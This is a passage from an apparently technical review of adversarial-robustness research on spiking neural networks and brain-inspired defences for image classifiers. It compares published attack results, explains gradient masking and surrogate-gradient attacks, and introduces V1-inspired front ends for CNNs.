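The spiking networks did better in five of the six PGD comparisons, but their accuracy under white-box attack was still below 7%. Spikes alone weren't enough to improve robustness, since the converted networks scored about the same as the ordinary ones under black-box attack and slightly worse under white-box attack.

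Sharmin and colleagues attribute the difference to coarse input and to leak. When they cut the number of steps in the trained VGG5 from 150 to 50, black-box FGSM accuracy rose by about 5 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.4. Increasing the leak by lowering λ to 0.95 added another 3 to 6 points. The converted network ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, and changing that number had almost no effect, because so many random spikes average out to the original pixel value.

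One of these effects doesn't need spiking neurons. Sharmin and colleagues also rounded the pixels to a few levels before encoding them. Cutting the number of levels from 16 to 4 raised the converted network's accuracy under black-box attack from about 21% to 28%, and an ordinary network given the same rounded pixels did about as well. Anyone who credits a gain to the Poisson code should therefore compare the code with plain rounding.

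They also passed a clean image and its adversarial version through a single layer of leaky neurons. The layer reduced the Euclidean length of the difference between the two from 0.6 to 0.3, whereas ReLU, the usual activation function in CNNs, left it unchanged. This reduction alone doesn't show much about robustness, because a layer that halves every value also halves the perturbation, along with the evidence for the correct label.

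Another experiment suggests that the white-box attack on the spiking networks was weak. Sharmin and colleagues made PGD images with each kind of network and tested them on a separately trained ordinary VGG5. Its accuracy fell to 4.7% on images made with another ordinary network, 13.8% on images made with the further-trained spiking network, and 31.7% on images made with the converted one. If surrogate gradients produce weaker attacks on an ordinary network, they may also produce weaker attacks on the spiking network they come from, which would account for some or all of the two-point advantage. The black-box figures avoid this problem, but attacks made with an ordinary network may transfer better to other ordinary networks than to spiking ones.

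### What happens with direct input

Poisson input is slow, and most later spiking networks use direct input, which needs only a few time steps. In *HIRE-SNN*, Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021) tested whether the robustness advantage remains with direct input. They trained spiking networks in the ordinary way with 6 to 10 time steps, then attacked them with the same ε and number of PGD steps as Sharmin and colleagues. White-box attacks again used a surrogate gradient, here a triangle that peaks at the threshold. Black-box attacks were generated on a copy of the same model trained from a different random start, so the attacks on spiking networks came from other spiking networks. As before, results for the ordinary network come first.

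| | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% / 87.9% | 2.0% / 5.3% | 6.4% / 6.7% |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% / 91.9% | 2.0% / 0.2% | 4.3% / 0.6% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% / 65.6% | 8.2% / 2.9% | 15.3% / 6.2% |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | 61.5% / 61.9% | 2.8% / 0.6% | 12.0% / 2.0% |

Every spiking network except VGG5 was less robust than its ordinary counterpart. The spiking VGG5 reached 35.5% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary version, but lost most of that accuracy under PGD. Using fewer time steps no longer helped, presumably because direct input reaches the first layer without the rounding that the number of time steps would otherwise control.

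Leak did not reliably absorb perturbations either. Kundu and colleagues found that a leaky layer shrank the difference between clean and perturbed images only when the leak was within a certain range. In a trained VGG5, the difference grew in some layers and shrank in others, whether or not the network classified the perturbed image correctly. This fits the four-step example, in which the same threshold absorbs one change and enlarges another.

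HIRE-SNN is a training method that restores some robustness. It splits the time steps into two periods, computes a gradient after each, and uses it to perturb the image for the next. On ResNet12 with CIFAR-10, this raised white-box PGD accuracy from 0.2% to 3.8%. When Kundu and colleagues trained VGG11 with random Gaussian noise of similar size instead, robustness did not noticeably improve. The benefit thus came from a form of adversarial training that takes little extra compute and also works on ordinary networks.

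### Does the timing of spikes help?

A network that only counts spikes makes little use of their timing. Ding and colleagues tested whether timing adds robustness, mainly with small three-layer networks on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They first converted ordinary networks to spiking ones without retraining. With the synchronised rate code, a converted network kept 96.41% accuracy on digits under a PGD attack with an L2 limit of 0.5, much higher than with Poisson or direct input.

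The paper calls this attack white-box, but the gradient came from the original network, which has no spike code. The attacker therefore knew the weights but not how the code would transform the perturbed pixels. Handwritten digits are also an easy case for any method that rounds, because much of each picture is plain background.

Ding and colleagues then trained spiking networks directly. Under black-box FGSM attacks, again computed from an ordinary network's gradient, networks trained on spike times were usually the most robust, followed by those trained with a surrogate for the threshold, then converted networks, then ordinary ones. Reading the answer from the first output spike also improved robustness for some input codes. In a test with stickers on stop signs, the ordinary network recognised 27.8% of the altered signs and a spiking network 55.6%. That spiking network took direct input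 and was read by counting output spikes, but it was trained on spike times. No combination of input code, output code and training rule did best against every attack.

They too found that attacks made with trained spiking networks were weak against ordinary networks. They read this as a sign that spiking networks resist attacks and are also poor at generating them. A simpler reading is that the approximate gradient misleads the attacker in both cases. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for spiking networks were still immature and that robustness to them was an open question.

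Spike timing also gives an attacker something new to change. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 100 recorded words, stored as streams of spikes, and moved one spike count at a time by a single 5-millisecond step. Dikmen tried all 725,070 possible moves, so the result doesn't depend on gradients. Of the 84 words the network originally classified correctly, 13 could be misclassified after a single move. Average accuracy over all moves rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because some moves corrected errors. A search guided by a surrogate gradient had to try nearly three-quarters of the moves before it found all the vulnerable words.

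### Neurons close to the threshold

The inputs of 0.74 and 0.76 in the worked example cause trouble because they leave the neuron near its threshold on the last step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that such neurons are what limits the robustness of directly trained spiking networks. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the potential U, the chance that the neuron's output flips is

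P(flip) = Φ( −|U − V| / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A neuron exactly at threshold flips half the time, a neuron one standard deviation away flips 16% of the time, and at two standard deviations it is about 2%.

The formula describes random noise, but neurons near the threshold also make deliberate attacks easier. Surrogate gradients usually peak at the threshold, so the neurons closest to it contribute most to the gradient an attacker uses. Wang and colleagues add a training penalty for every neuron whose potential lies within a margin of the threshold, and they add noise to the potential so that the chance of firing changes gradually. Together, these changes reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

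They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with direct input, four time steps and ε = 8/255, attacking through surrogate gradients. Without any defence, a spiking wide ResNet had 93.3% clean accuracy, 14.1% under FGSM and 0% under seven steps of PGD. With the two remedies, clean accuracy fell to 88.8% and robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy with both remedies |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.4% |
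| PGD, 7 steps | 11.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 6.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.5% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.5% |

A likely explanation is that the penalty makes neurons harder to flip, which is real robustness, but also moves them to where the surrogate gradient is small. The second effect is only gradient masking, so an attack still succeeds given enough steps.

The remedies helped more when combined with adversarial training. Added to a regularised form of it, they raised accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 14.2% to 33.1%. The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 38.1% accuracy under 20 steps. The ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had the same clean accuracy and kept 45.8% under 20 steps at the same ε. The two networks differ in architecture and in the strength of the attacks used in training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows no sign of an advantage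 from spikes.

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report much higher accuracy under attack without any defence. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and a phase code, in which a spike's weight halves at each step, like the digits of a binary number. Their best network kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was only 73.3%, about 20 points below that of typical spiking networks on this dataset.

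Luu and Luu attacked through an arctangent-shaped surrogate gradient and traced the result to how many of the gradient's values were zero. Many of the zeros came from max pooling, a common CNN operation that keeps the largest value in each small patch and passes no gradient to the others. Replacing max pooling with averaging lowered accuracy under PGD to 33.3% and raised clean accuracy to 75.3%, so part of the apparent robustness came from an ordinary CNN component. Luu and Luu also suspect that obscured gradients influence the results. As Dikmen notes, other researchers have found that the choice of surrogate in an attack can materially change how robust a spiking network appears, so all of these white-box figures are provisional.

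### Corruptions and burst firing

Corruptions such as fog and blur aren't computed from a network's gradients, so they are a cleaner test of whether spikes absorb small changes. In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained spiking networks and ordinary ones with matching architectures on clean images, then tested them on corrupted images. The standard spiking networks were less robust. On CIFAR10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, an ordinary network averaged 84.7% accuracy and a leaky integrate-and-fire version 82.9%. The gap was much wider on ImageNet-C, where an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 34.4% and a standard spiking version 24.3%. Lower clean accuracy explains some of that gap, but the spiking network also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy, 39% against 49%.

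Zhang and colleagues blame the all-or-nothing spike. They counted how often noise switched a neuron between silent and active, and found that this happened considerably more in networks with binary spikes than in ordinary ones. Their alternative imitates *bursts*, the rapid volleys of spikes that many biological neurons produce. At each step the neuron can emit up to four spikes, depending on how far its potential exceeds the threshold:

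number of spikes = min( 4, ⌊ max(U − V, 0) + ½ ⌋ )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and U and V are in units of the threshold. A small change near a boundary now alters the output by one spike out of four instead of switching the neuron fully on or off. In the same model, bursts raised average accuracy on CIFAR10-C from 84.8% to 86.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's accuracy.

The full method also has a penalty on large weights, and on ImageNet-C it brought spiking networks closer to ordinary ones without catching up:

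| Average accuracy on ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 34.4% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, activations rounded to 16 levels | 27.8% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Standard spiking network | 24.3% | 28.0% | 26.6% |
| Burst spiking network | 31.6% | 36.3% | 32.4% |

The row with rounded activations is a useful non-biological control. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the activations of ordinary networks, the networks lost 7 to 10 points, although they should have become more robust if rounding absorbed perturbations. Bursts help by making a spiking neuron's output more finely graded, and so more like an ordinary unit's.

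Under attack, the burst networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. Seven steps of PGD, using the input gradient with an arctangent-shaped surrogate inside the burst neurons, left 14.6% accuracy in the burst version of one architecture and 15.3% in its ordinary counterpart. On CIFAR-100, the burst network scored 13.0% and the ordinary one 8.1%, but the burst network scored 4.9% without its penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply this penalty to the ordinary network. Such penalties are common in ordinary networks, although this version depends on which neurons are active.

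Coding information in spike timing may make a network more robust to corruptions than coding it in spike counts. Lu and colleagues compared two spiking ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, one using their timing code and the other counting spikes. The timing network was consistently more accurate on corrupted images, even though its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was higher (6.4% against 5.4%). Both networks were spiking, so the result doesn't show whether either would beat a standard CNN.

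## Why attacks can fail on saturated and spiking networks that are not robust

If an attack computes a gradient of zero, it does not change the image, so even a fragile network keeps its accuracy. This happened with one of the first brain-inspired defences, and the same problem makes many published figures for spiking networks hard to trust.

### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The simple classifier described earlier was easy to attack because it added up thousands of tiny changes. Nayebi and Ganguli argue that a biological neuron can't do this because parts of its dendrites behave like switches, so only about 10 to 100 inputs add up linearly, and most of the switches are far from flipping.

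They trained ordinary networks, without modeling dendrites, using a penalty that pushes each unit into a flat part of its activation function, where the unit is *saturated*. One of these functions was the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The penalty for each sigmoid unit was the function's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The networks classified handwritten digits, and the attack was FGSM with an L∞ limit of ε = 0.25. The saturated networks never saw an adversarial image in training, but they beat networks that had trained on FGSM images:

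| Accuracy under FGSM | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| ReLU network | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| CNN | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

Running the attacks for longer helped little. In one case, 30 million steps were not enough to make a saturated network classify a 3 as a 7.

Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks and examined their gradients. In the sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient's values were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

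For example, suppose the input to a sigmoid unit is 20. Its output y is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, and its slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the output rounds to exactly 1. Backpropagation then computes the slope, y(1 − y), as 0, and no gradient passes through the unit. The true slope, though tiny, would have been enough for FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign.

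To fix this, Brendel and Bethge shrank the input to each sigmoid while computing the gradient. Halving the input in this example barely changes the output, to 0.99995, but raises the slope to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent. They used the resulting gradient to make adversarial images and tested these on the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the 2.5% that an ordinary network scored under plain FGSM. In the ReLU version, the saturation was in the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. Scaling the scores down to compute the attack's gradient cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

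This does not prove that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks would have failed, because Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and tested no CNN. The image kept changing during the 30-million-step attack, so the gradient wasn't exactly zero. However, the optimiser enlarges small gradients, so it may have been following rounding errors.

Nayebi and Ganguli also gave an argument that doesn't depend on gradients. In a linear classifier, an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, that sum is small relative to the weights' Euclidean length, so the attacker needs a larger ε. Saturated networks had weights like this, as brains do. In simulations of a linear classifier, such weights raised the required perturbation by almost 40% compared with normally distributed weights,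 and by more when they came from the saturated networks. The effect may be real, but it wasn't large enough to protect Brendel and Bethge's networks.

### Choosing a slope for the spike

Higher-precision arithmetic can recover a saturated sigmoid's slope. With 64-bit numbers, the computed slope is still nonzero at an input of 20, but it rounds to zero at 40. A spike threshold has no usable slope at any precision, so the attacker has to use a surrogate gradient instead.

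A common choice is a triangle centred on the threshold:

slope = max(0, w − |U − V|) / w²

Here U is the membrane potential, V the threshold and w the triangle's half-width. The area under the triangle is always 1, so a narrower triangle is also taller. For a neuron whose potential is 0.5 below its threshold, the slope is 0.5 if w is 1. If w is 0.25, the slope is zero and no gradient passes through the neuron.

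A narrow surrogate is closer to the real step, since a small perturbation can only flip neurons that are already near their thresholds. But it blocks the gradient at every other neuron, so in a deep network little of the gradient may reach the image. A wide surrogate lets the gradient through, but it includes neurons that the perturbation can't flip, so the attack may change pixels in the wrong direction. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls the first problem gradient vanishing and the second gradient mismatch.

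Many evaluations attack a network with the same surrogate gradient used to train it. The surrogate's designers chose it because it trains the weights well, but an attack needs a good gradient for the pixels of one image. A crude slope can be good enough for training, which averages over many images and updates, yet may be too inaccurate to attack a single image. If the attack fails for this reason, the network looks robust even if it is not.

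In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate matters by changing only the surrogate that the attack used and leaving each network unchanged. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with ε of about 8/255. Attack success here means the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

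On an undefended spiking VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, attack success ranged from 17.4% with one surrogate to 94.6% with another. Someone who used only the weakest surrogate would have concluded that the network kept over four-fifths of its accuracy under attack. The best surrogate also varied between networks. One shaped like the slope of an arctangent usually worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A piecewise exponential worked best on ImageNet, although it was one of the worst on the CIFAR VGG-16s.

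Adversarially trained networks showed the same problem, to varying degrees. On CIFAR-100, attack success against a network trained with HIRE-SNN, described in the last section, ranged from 26.2% to 95.9%. Xu and colleagues also trained spiking networks on CIFAR-10 with a recent adversarial training method designed for CNNs, and attack success against them varied less, from 34.1% to 56.0%. These networks resisted attacks with every surrogate to some extent, but their clean accuracy was only 66.8%.

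### Trying many surrogates at once

If no surrogate is best in every case, an attacker can try several. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) attacked each image in 19 ways and counted the network as fooled if any attack worked. Sixteen of the attacks used triangular, exponential or rectangular surrogates of various widths and heights. The other three approximated the spikes differently, for example by treating each neuron as a ReLU in the backward pass.

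They tested two kinds of spiking VGG11 on CIFAR-10. One was an existing adversarially trained spiking network. The other was their own, made by copying the weights of an adversarially trained ordinary network into spiking neurons and then fine-tuning the weights and thresholds with more adversarial training. Both had used a triangle with w = 1 in training. The table gives accuracy under FGSM with ε = 8/255:

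| Attacker's surrogate | Existing spiking network | Converted network |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, w = 3 | 43.2% | 83.6% |
| Triangle, w = 2 | 39.3% | 74.4% |
| Triangle, w = 1 (as in training) | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| Triangle, w = 0.5 | 82.2% | 39.3% |
| Triangle, w = 0.25 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| All 19 attacks combined | 32.8% | 33.9% |

A narrower triangular surrogate than the one used in training made the attack much stronger against the converted network but almost ineffective against the existing one. The converted network seemed almost nine points more robust when attacked with the training surrogate, but the two networks were about equally robust under the combined attack.

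The existing network's designers had reported 21.2% accuracy under seven steps of PGD. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure with the training surrogate. Their combined attack, also with seven steps, lowered accuracy to 13.5%. A stronger attack, which tried to push each image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, reduced accuracy to 7.7%.

### Attacking the firing rate

Another approach avoids giving every spike its own slope. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested whether the networks used spike timing by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes while keeping their number the same. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than one percentage point in all five networks tested. In one network it fell from 93.1% to 92.2%, and in another it rose slightly. Almost all the useful information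 was therefore in the firing rates.

An attacker can therefore treat each spiking neuron as an ordinary unit whose output is its firing rate. Given a constant input I, a neuron without leak fires at a rate of about I/V, up to a maximum of one spike per step. The curve is flat beyond that point, which would bring back the saturation problem, so Bu and colleagues stretched the rising part of the curve to reach its maximum at 2V. Its slope is then 1/(2V) for inputs between 0 and 2V, and zero elsewhere. For leaky neurons, they used two straight segments with different slopes.

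Their VGG-11 with eight time steps and no leak had 93.1% clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, FGSM with an ordinary surrogate gradient fooled it on 86.3% of images, and the rate-based gradient raised this to 93.7%. Five steps of PGD fooled it on more than 99% of images with either gradient. An attacker who takes a few steps can thus break undefended spiking networks with direct input using an ordinary surrogate gradient.

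In later tests with 100 attack steps on adversarially trained spiking networks, the rate-based attack was clearly weaker than the attack using the training surrogate. Earlier comparisons had used at most ten steps, which favours attacks that progress quickly at first over those that do the most damage when given more steps.

### A surrogate that adapts to each neuron

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran those longer tests in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*. They argue that one surrogate width can't suit a whole network, because some neurons stay close to their thresholds and others stay far away. Their attack therefore sets a separate width for each neuron, time step and image.

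They first define how far a surrogate g has vanished at a neuron whose potential is a distance x from its threshold:

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −x to x

This is the fraction of the area under the surrogate gradient that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's membrane potential does. It is 0 for a neuron exactly at threshold and approaches 1 for a neuron far out in the tail, where the surrogate passes little gradient.

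During an attack the image changes at every step, so each neuron's distance from its threshold changes too. Wang and colleagues prove that G is a concave function of this distance (it rises more and more slowly), so the average of G over many distances is at most G at the average distance. The attacker can therefore choose a limit A on vanishing and sharpen the surrogate until vanishing reaches A at the neuron's average distance. Average vanishing is then at most A, and the surrogate is as close to the real step as that limit allows.

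For the arctangent surrogate, the resulting sharpness is

α = (2/π) · tan(πA/2) / (average distance from threshold)

With A = 0.87, a neuron whose average distance from its threshold is 0.1 gets a sharpness α of about 31, and one whose average distance is 1.0 gets about 3. The attack keeps a running average of each neuron's distance and updates α at every step. It also adds a margin to the average when distances vary a lot, which makes the surrogate a little flatter.

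Even with better gradients, PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so Wang and colleagues changed the optimiser as well. PGD moves every pixel by a full step, however erratic its gradient. Their version keeps a running average m of each pixel's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the pixel by

step = clip( η · m / √v, −η, η )

where η is the largest step allowed. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays small while v does not, so the pixel hardly moves. The clipping stops any single pixel from jumping too far. A similar optimiser without clipping did well in short runs but fell behind Auto-PGD in longer ones.

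They tested networks trained with several forms of adversarial training, using 100 steps and ε = 8/255. CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for answering differently on clean and perturbed versions of an image. The last three columns give attack success:

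| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 78.7% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, constrained weights | 80.0% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse gradients | 77.9% | 60.8% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 51.9% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
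| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% | 84.3% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard | 79.7% | 36.1% | 47.0% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.6% | 34.2% | 36.2% | 36.8% |

Wang and colleagues never define attack success, and converting these figures to robust accuracy depends on the definition. It could be the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, or the share of all test images that the network gets wrong under attack. The CIFAR10-DVS figures suggest the second definition, because they are all multiples of 0.1%, which fits a test set of 1,000 images but not the roughly 797 that the network classified correctly.

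If so, robust accuracy is 100% minus attack success, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 24.6% to 11.6%. Under the other definition, it fell from 19.4% to 9.1%. Either way, the usual attack had made the network look more than twice as robust as it was.

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack made the biggest difference, 16 points, to the network trained to have sparse gradients. That network was still more robust than the one with standard training, so the defence did more than mask gradients. But sparse gradients also make attacks stall, so any defence that relies on them needs testing against a stronger attack. This includes the penalty on near-threshold neurons from the last section, which *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* describes as increasing gradient sparsity.

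Much of the improvement came from adapting the surrogate to each neuron. With the new optimiser and the triangular surrogate used in training, the attack succeeded 75.1% of the time on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Searching for the best single width raised this to 81.1%, and adapting the width to each neuron raised it to 89.5%, slightly above the main figure reported for the arctangent surrogate. The adaptive attack took about a third more computing time than the attack that used the training surrogate.

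The size of the correction depended on the type of neuron and input code. All the networks below had standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Spiking network | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky neurons, 4 steps | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Leaky neurons, 8 steps | 79.0% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| No leak, 4 steps | 77.2% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
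| Parallel spiking neurons, 4 steps | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% |
| Leaky neurons, Poisson input, 4 steps | 71.8% | 59.6% | 62.8% |

A parallel spiking neuron has no reset and computes its potential from the inputs at all time steps at once. Networks of these neurons had a robust accuracy of only 1.4% under the adaptive attack. An older attack, designed around a different neuron model, succeeded on only 44.7% of images, which would wrongly suggest a robust accuracy of about 55%.

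The robust accuracy of Poisson-coded networks changed much less. It was still about 37%, the highest of any CIFAR-10 network in these tests, although their clean accuracy was seven points lower than with direct input. The random input may have made them more robust. But the attack ran for only 50 steps and averaged each gradient over just ten random draws, so it may also have been too weak. The section on neural variability discusses how well such averaging works.

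Even the 11.6% for the standard network is an upper limit on its true robustness, because attack success was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

### Signs of a masked gradient

The warning signs described in the first section can show that an attack is failing even when no better one is available. For example, when Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked their converted VGG11 using the training surrogate, twenty steps of white-box PGD left 37.4% accuracy, while perturbations made on the ordinary network from which the VGG11 was converted left only 29.8%. With all their surrogates combined, the white-box attack left 13.2%, making it stronger than the transfer attack, as it should be.

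Extra attack steps did not help on Bu and colleagues' Poisson-coded VGG-11. With an ordinary surrogate gradient, single-step FGSM fooled the network on 55.0% of images and five-step PGD on only 51.9%. With the rate-based gradient, the figures were 58.0% and 57.1%. Both sets of figures are therefore weak evidence of how robust the network is.

Looking at the gradient itself can be quicker. Brendel and Bethge explained why FGSM had failed just by counting the zeros in the gradient. Plotting the loss at each attack step also helps. If the loss is still climbing when the attack stops, more steps would probably have found more errors.

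Evaluators also raise ε to see whether accuracy falls to near zero, and add random noise to see whether it causes errors that gradient-based attacks missed. Özdenizci and Legenstein's evaluation passed both checks. The combined attack reduced every network's accuracy to under 1% beyond ε = 16/255, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 lowered accuracy by at most 3 points.

An attack can pass such checks and still be weak. Özdenizci and Legenstein point out that earlier studies of spiking networks, including HIRE-SNN, relied on five standard checks and never varied the surrogate. Xu and colleagues' results for HIRE-SNN show how much such an evaluation can overstate robustness. If accuracy under attack varies by tens of percentage points with the attacker's choice of surrogate, only the lowest figure is informative, and an untried surrogate may lower it further.

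### Spiking networks against matched CNNs

Wang and colleagues tested no ordinary networks. Their results show that earlier figures for spiking networks were too high, but not that spiking networks are less robust than CNNs. Özdenizci and Legenstein's conversion method allows a closer comparison, because each spiking network has the same architecture as an ordinary one and starts from its weights. They used standard adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255:

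| Architecture, dataset and training | Ordinary | Spiking, training surrogate | Spiking, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, standard | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, MART | 27.5% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, standard | 9.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.7% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, MART | 14.7% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

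The spiking network appears more robust in five of the six pairs when the attack uses the training surrogate, but it is less robust in all six under the combined attack.

The combined attack is somewhat unfair to the spiking networks, since it makes 19 attempts on each image and the attack on the ordinary networks made only one. But the ordinary networks were also tested with AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, and their accuracy was still between 7.1% and 27.6%. The strongest attack on the spiking networks reduced their accuracy to between 5.4% and 16.1%, and the ordinary network was more accurate in every pair.

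The deficit may come from how the spiking networks were trained rather than from the spikes themselves. After conversion, the networks went through 60 to 80 further passes over the training data, with single-step attacks that were weaker than the ten-step PGD used on the ordinary networks. This fine-tuning could have reduced their original robustness. Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial training of spiking networks usually relies on five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate, so the networks learn to resist attacks that barely work. Better attacks during training might produce considerably more robust spiking networks.

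For now, adversarially trained spiking networks look much less robust than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' spiking VGG9, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, had 82.1% clean accuracy and about 12% robust accuracy. Özdenizci and Legenstein's ordinary VGG11, adversarially trained on the same dataset at the same ε, had 85.1% clean accuracy and 45.1% under AutoAttack. The architectures and training details differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 33 points.

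In a comparison without adversarial training, Bu and colleagues tested six spiking VGG-11s with different amounts of leak, using an ordinary VGG-11 with rounded activations as a control. Under FGSM with an ordinary surrogate, the spiking networks did about as well as the ordinary one, some slightly better and some slightly worse. With the rate-based gradient, all six did worse. This counts against the earlier finding, from much smaller networks, that leak makes spiking networks more robust, though a one-step attack on one dataset is limited evidence.

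Spiking networks did better against an attacker without gradients. Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. After 5,000 queries per image, Özdenizci and Legenstein's converted VGG11 kept 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary network it came from kept 33.0%. On CIFAR-100 the difference was smaller, 18.8% against 15.5%. Perhaps a random search misses small improvements on a spiking network, because a change to the image that alters no spikes leaves the output exactly as it was. That would make errors harder to find but no rarer, and an attacker who knows the weights still finds them.

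## Front ends modelled on the retina and primary visual cortex

A front end changes only the first operations on the image and passes the result to an ordinary trained CNN, whereas spiking networks change how every unit computes. In primates, the retina does the earliest visual processing and sends signals through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) to the primary visual cortex (V1). Researchers have built front ends that imitate each of these stages, and others that imitate the way the eyes sample a scene.

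Ordinary training lets a CNN's first layer learn any filter that lowers the loss, including filters that respond to pixel patterns too faint for people to see. If designers fix the first layer's filters instead, a perturbation can reach later layers only through those filters. This may remove some damaging perturbations, but an attacker who knows the filters can design perturbations that pass through them.

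### A model of V1 in front of a CNN

Dapello and colleagues call their fixed V1 model the VOneBlock, and a CNN fitted with it a VOneNet. They replace the CNN's first block with the VOneBlock before training on ImageNet. The VOneBlock has three stages: filters, cells and noise.

There are 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds most to stripes or edges that match it in direction and width:

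G(x, y) = exp( −u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ² ) · cos( 2πf·u + φ )

u = x cos θ + y sin θ, v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x and y give a position in the patch, and u and v give the same position measured across and along the stripes. The angle θ sets the stripes' orientation, f sets their spatial frequency (how many fit into a given distance), and φ sets where the light stripes fall. The patch's size and shape depend on σᵤ and σᵥ. For each filter, Dapello and colleagues drew the orientation, frequency, size and shape at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys.

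Half the channels then act as simple cells and half as complex cells, two types of neuron found in V1. A simple cell outputs its filter's response if that is positive, and zero otherwise. A complex cell combines the responses r₁ and r₂ of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and its output depends on r₁² + r₂². When a striped pattern slides sideways, r₁ and r₂ rise and fall like a cosine and a sine, so the sum of their squares stays the same. A complex cell therefore responds to stripes of the right width and direction wherever they fall within its patch.

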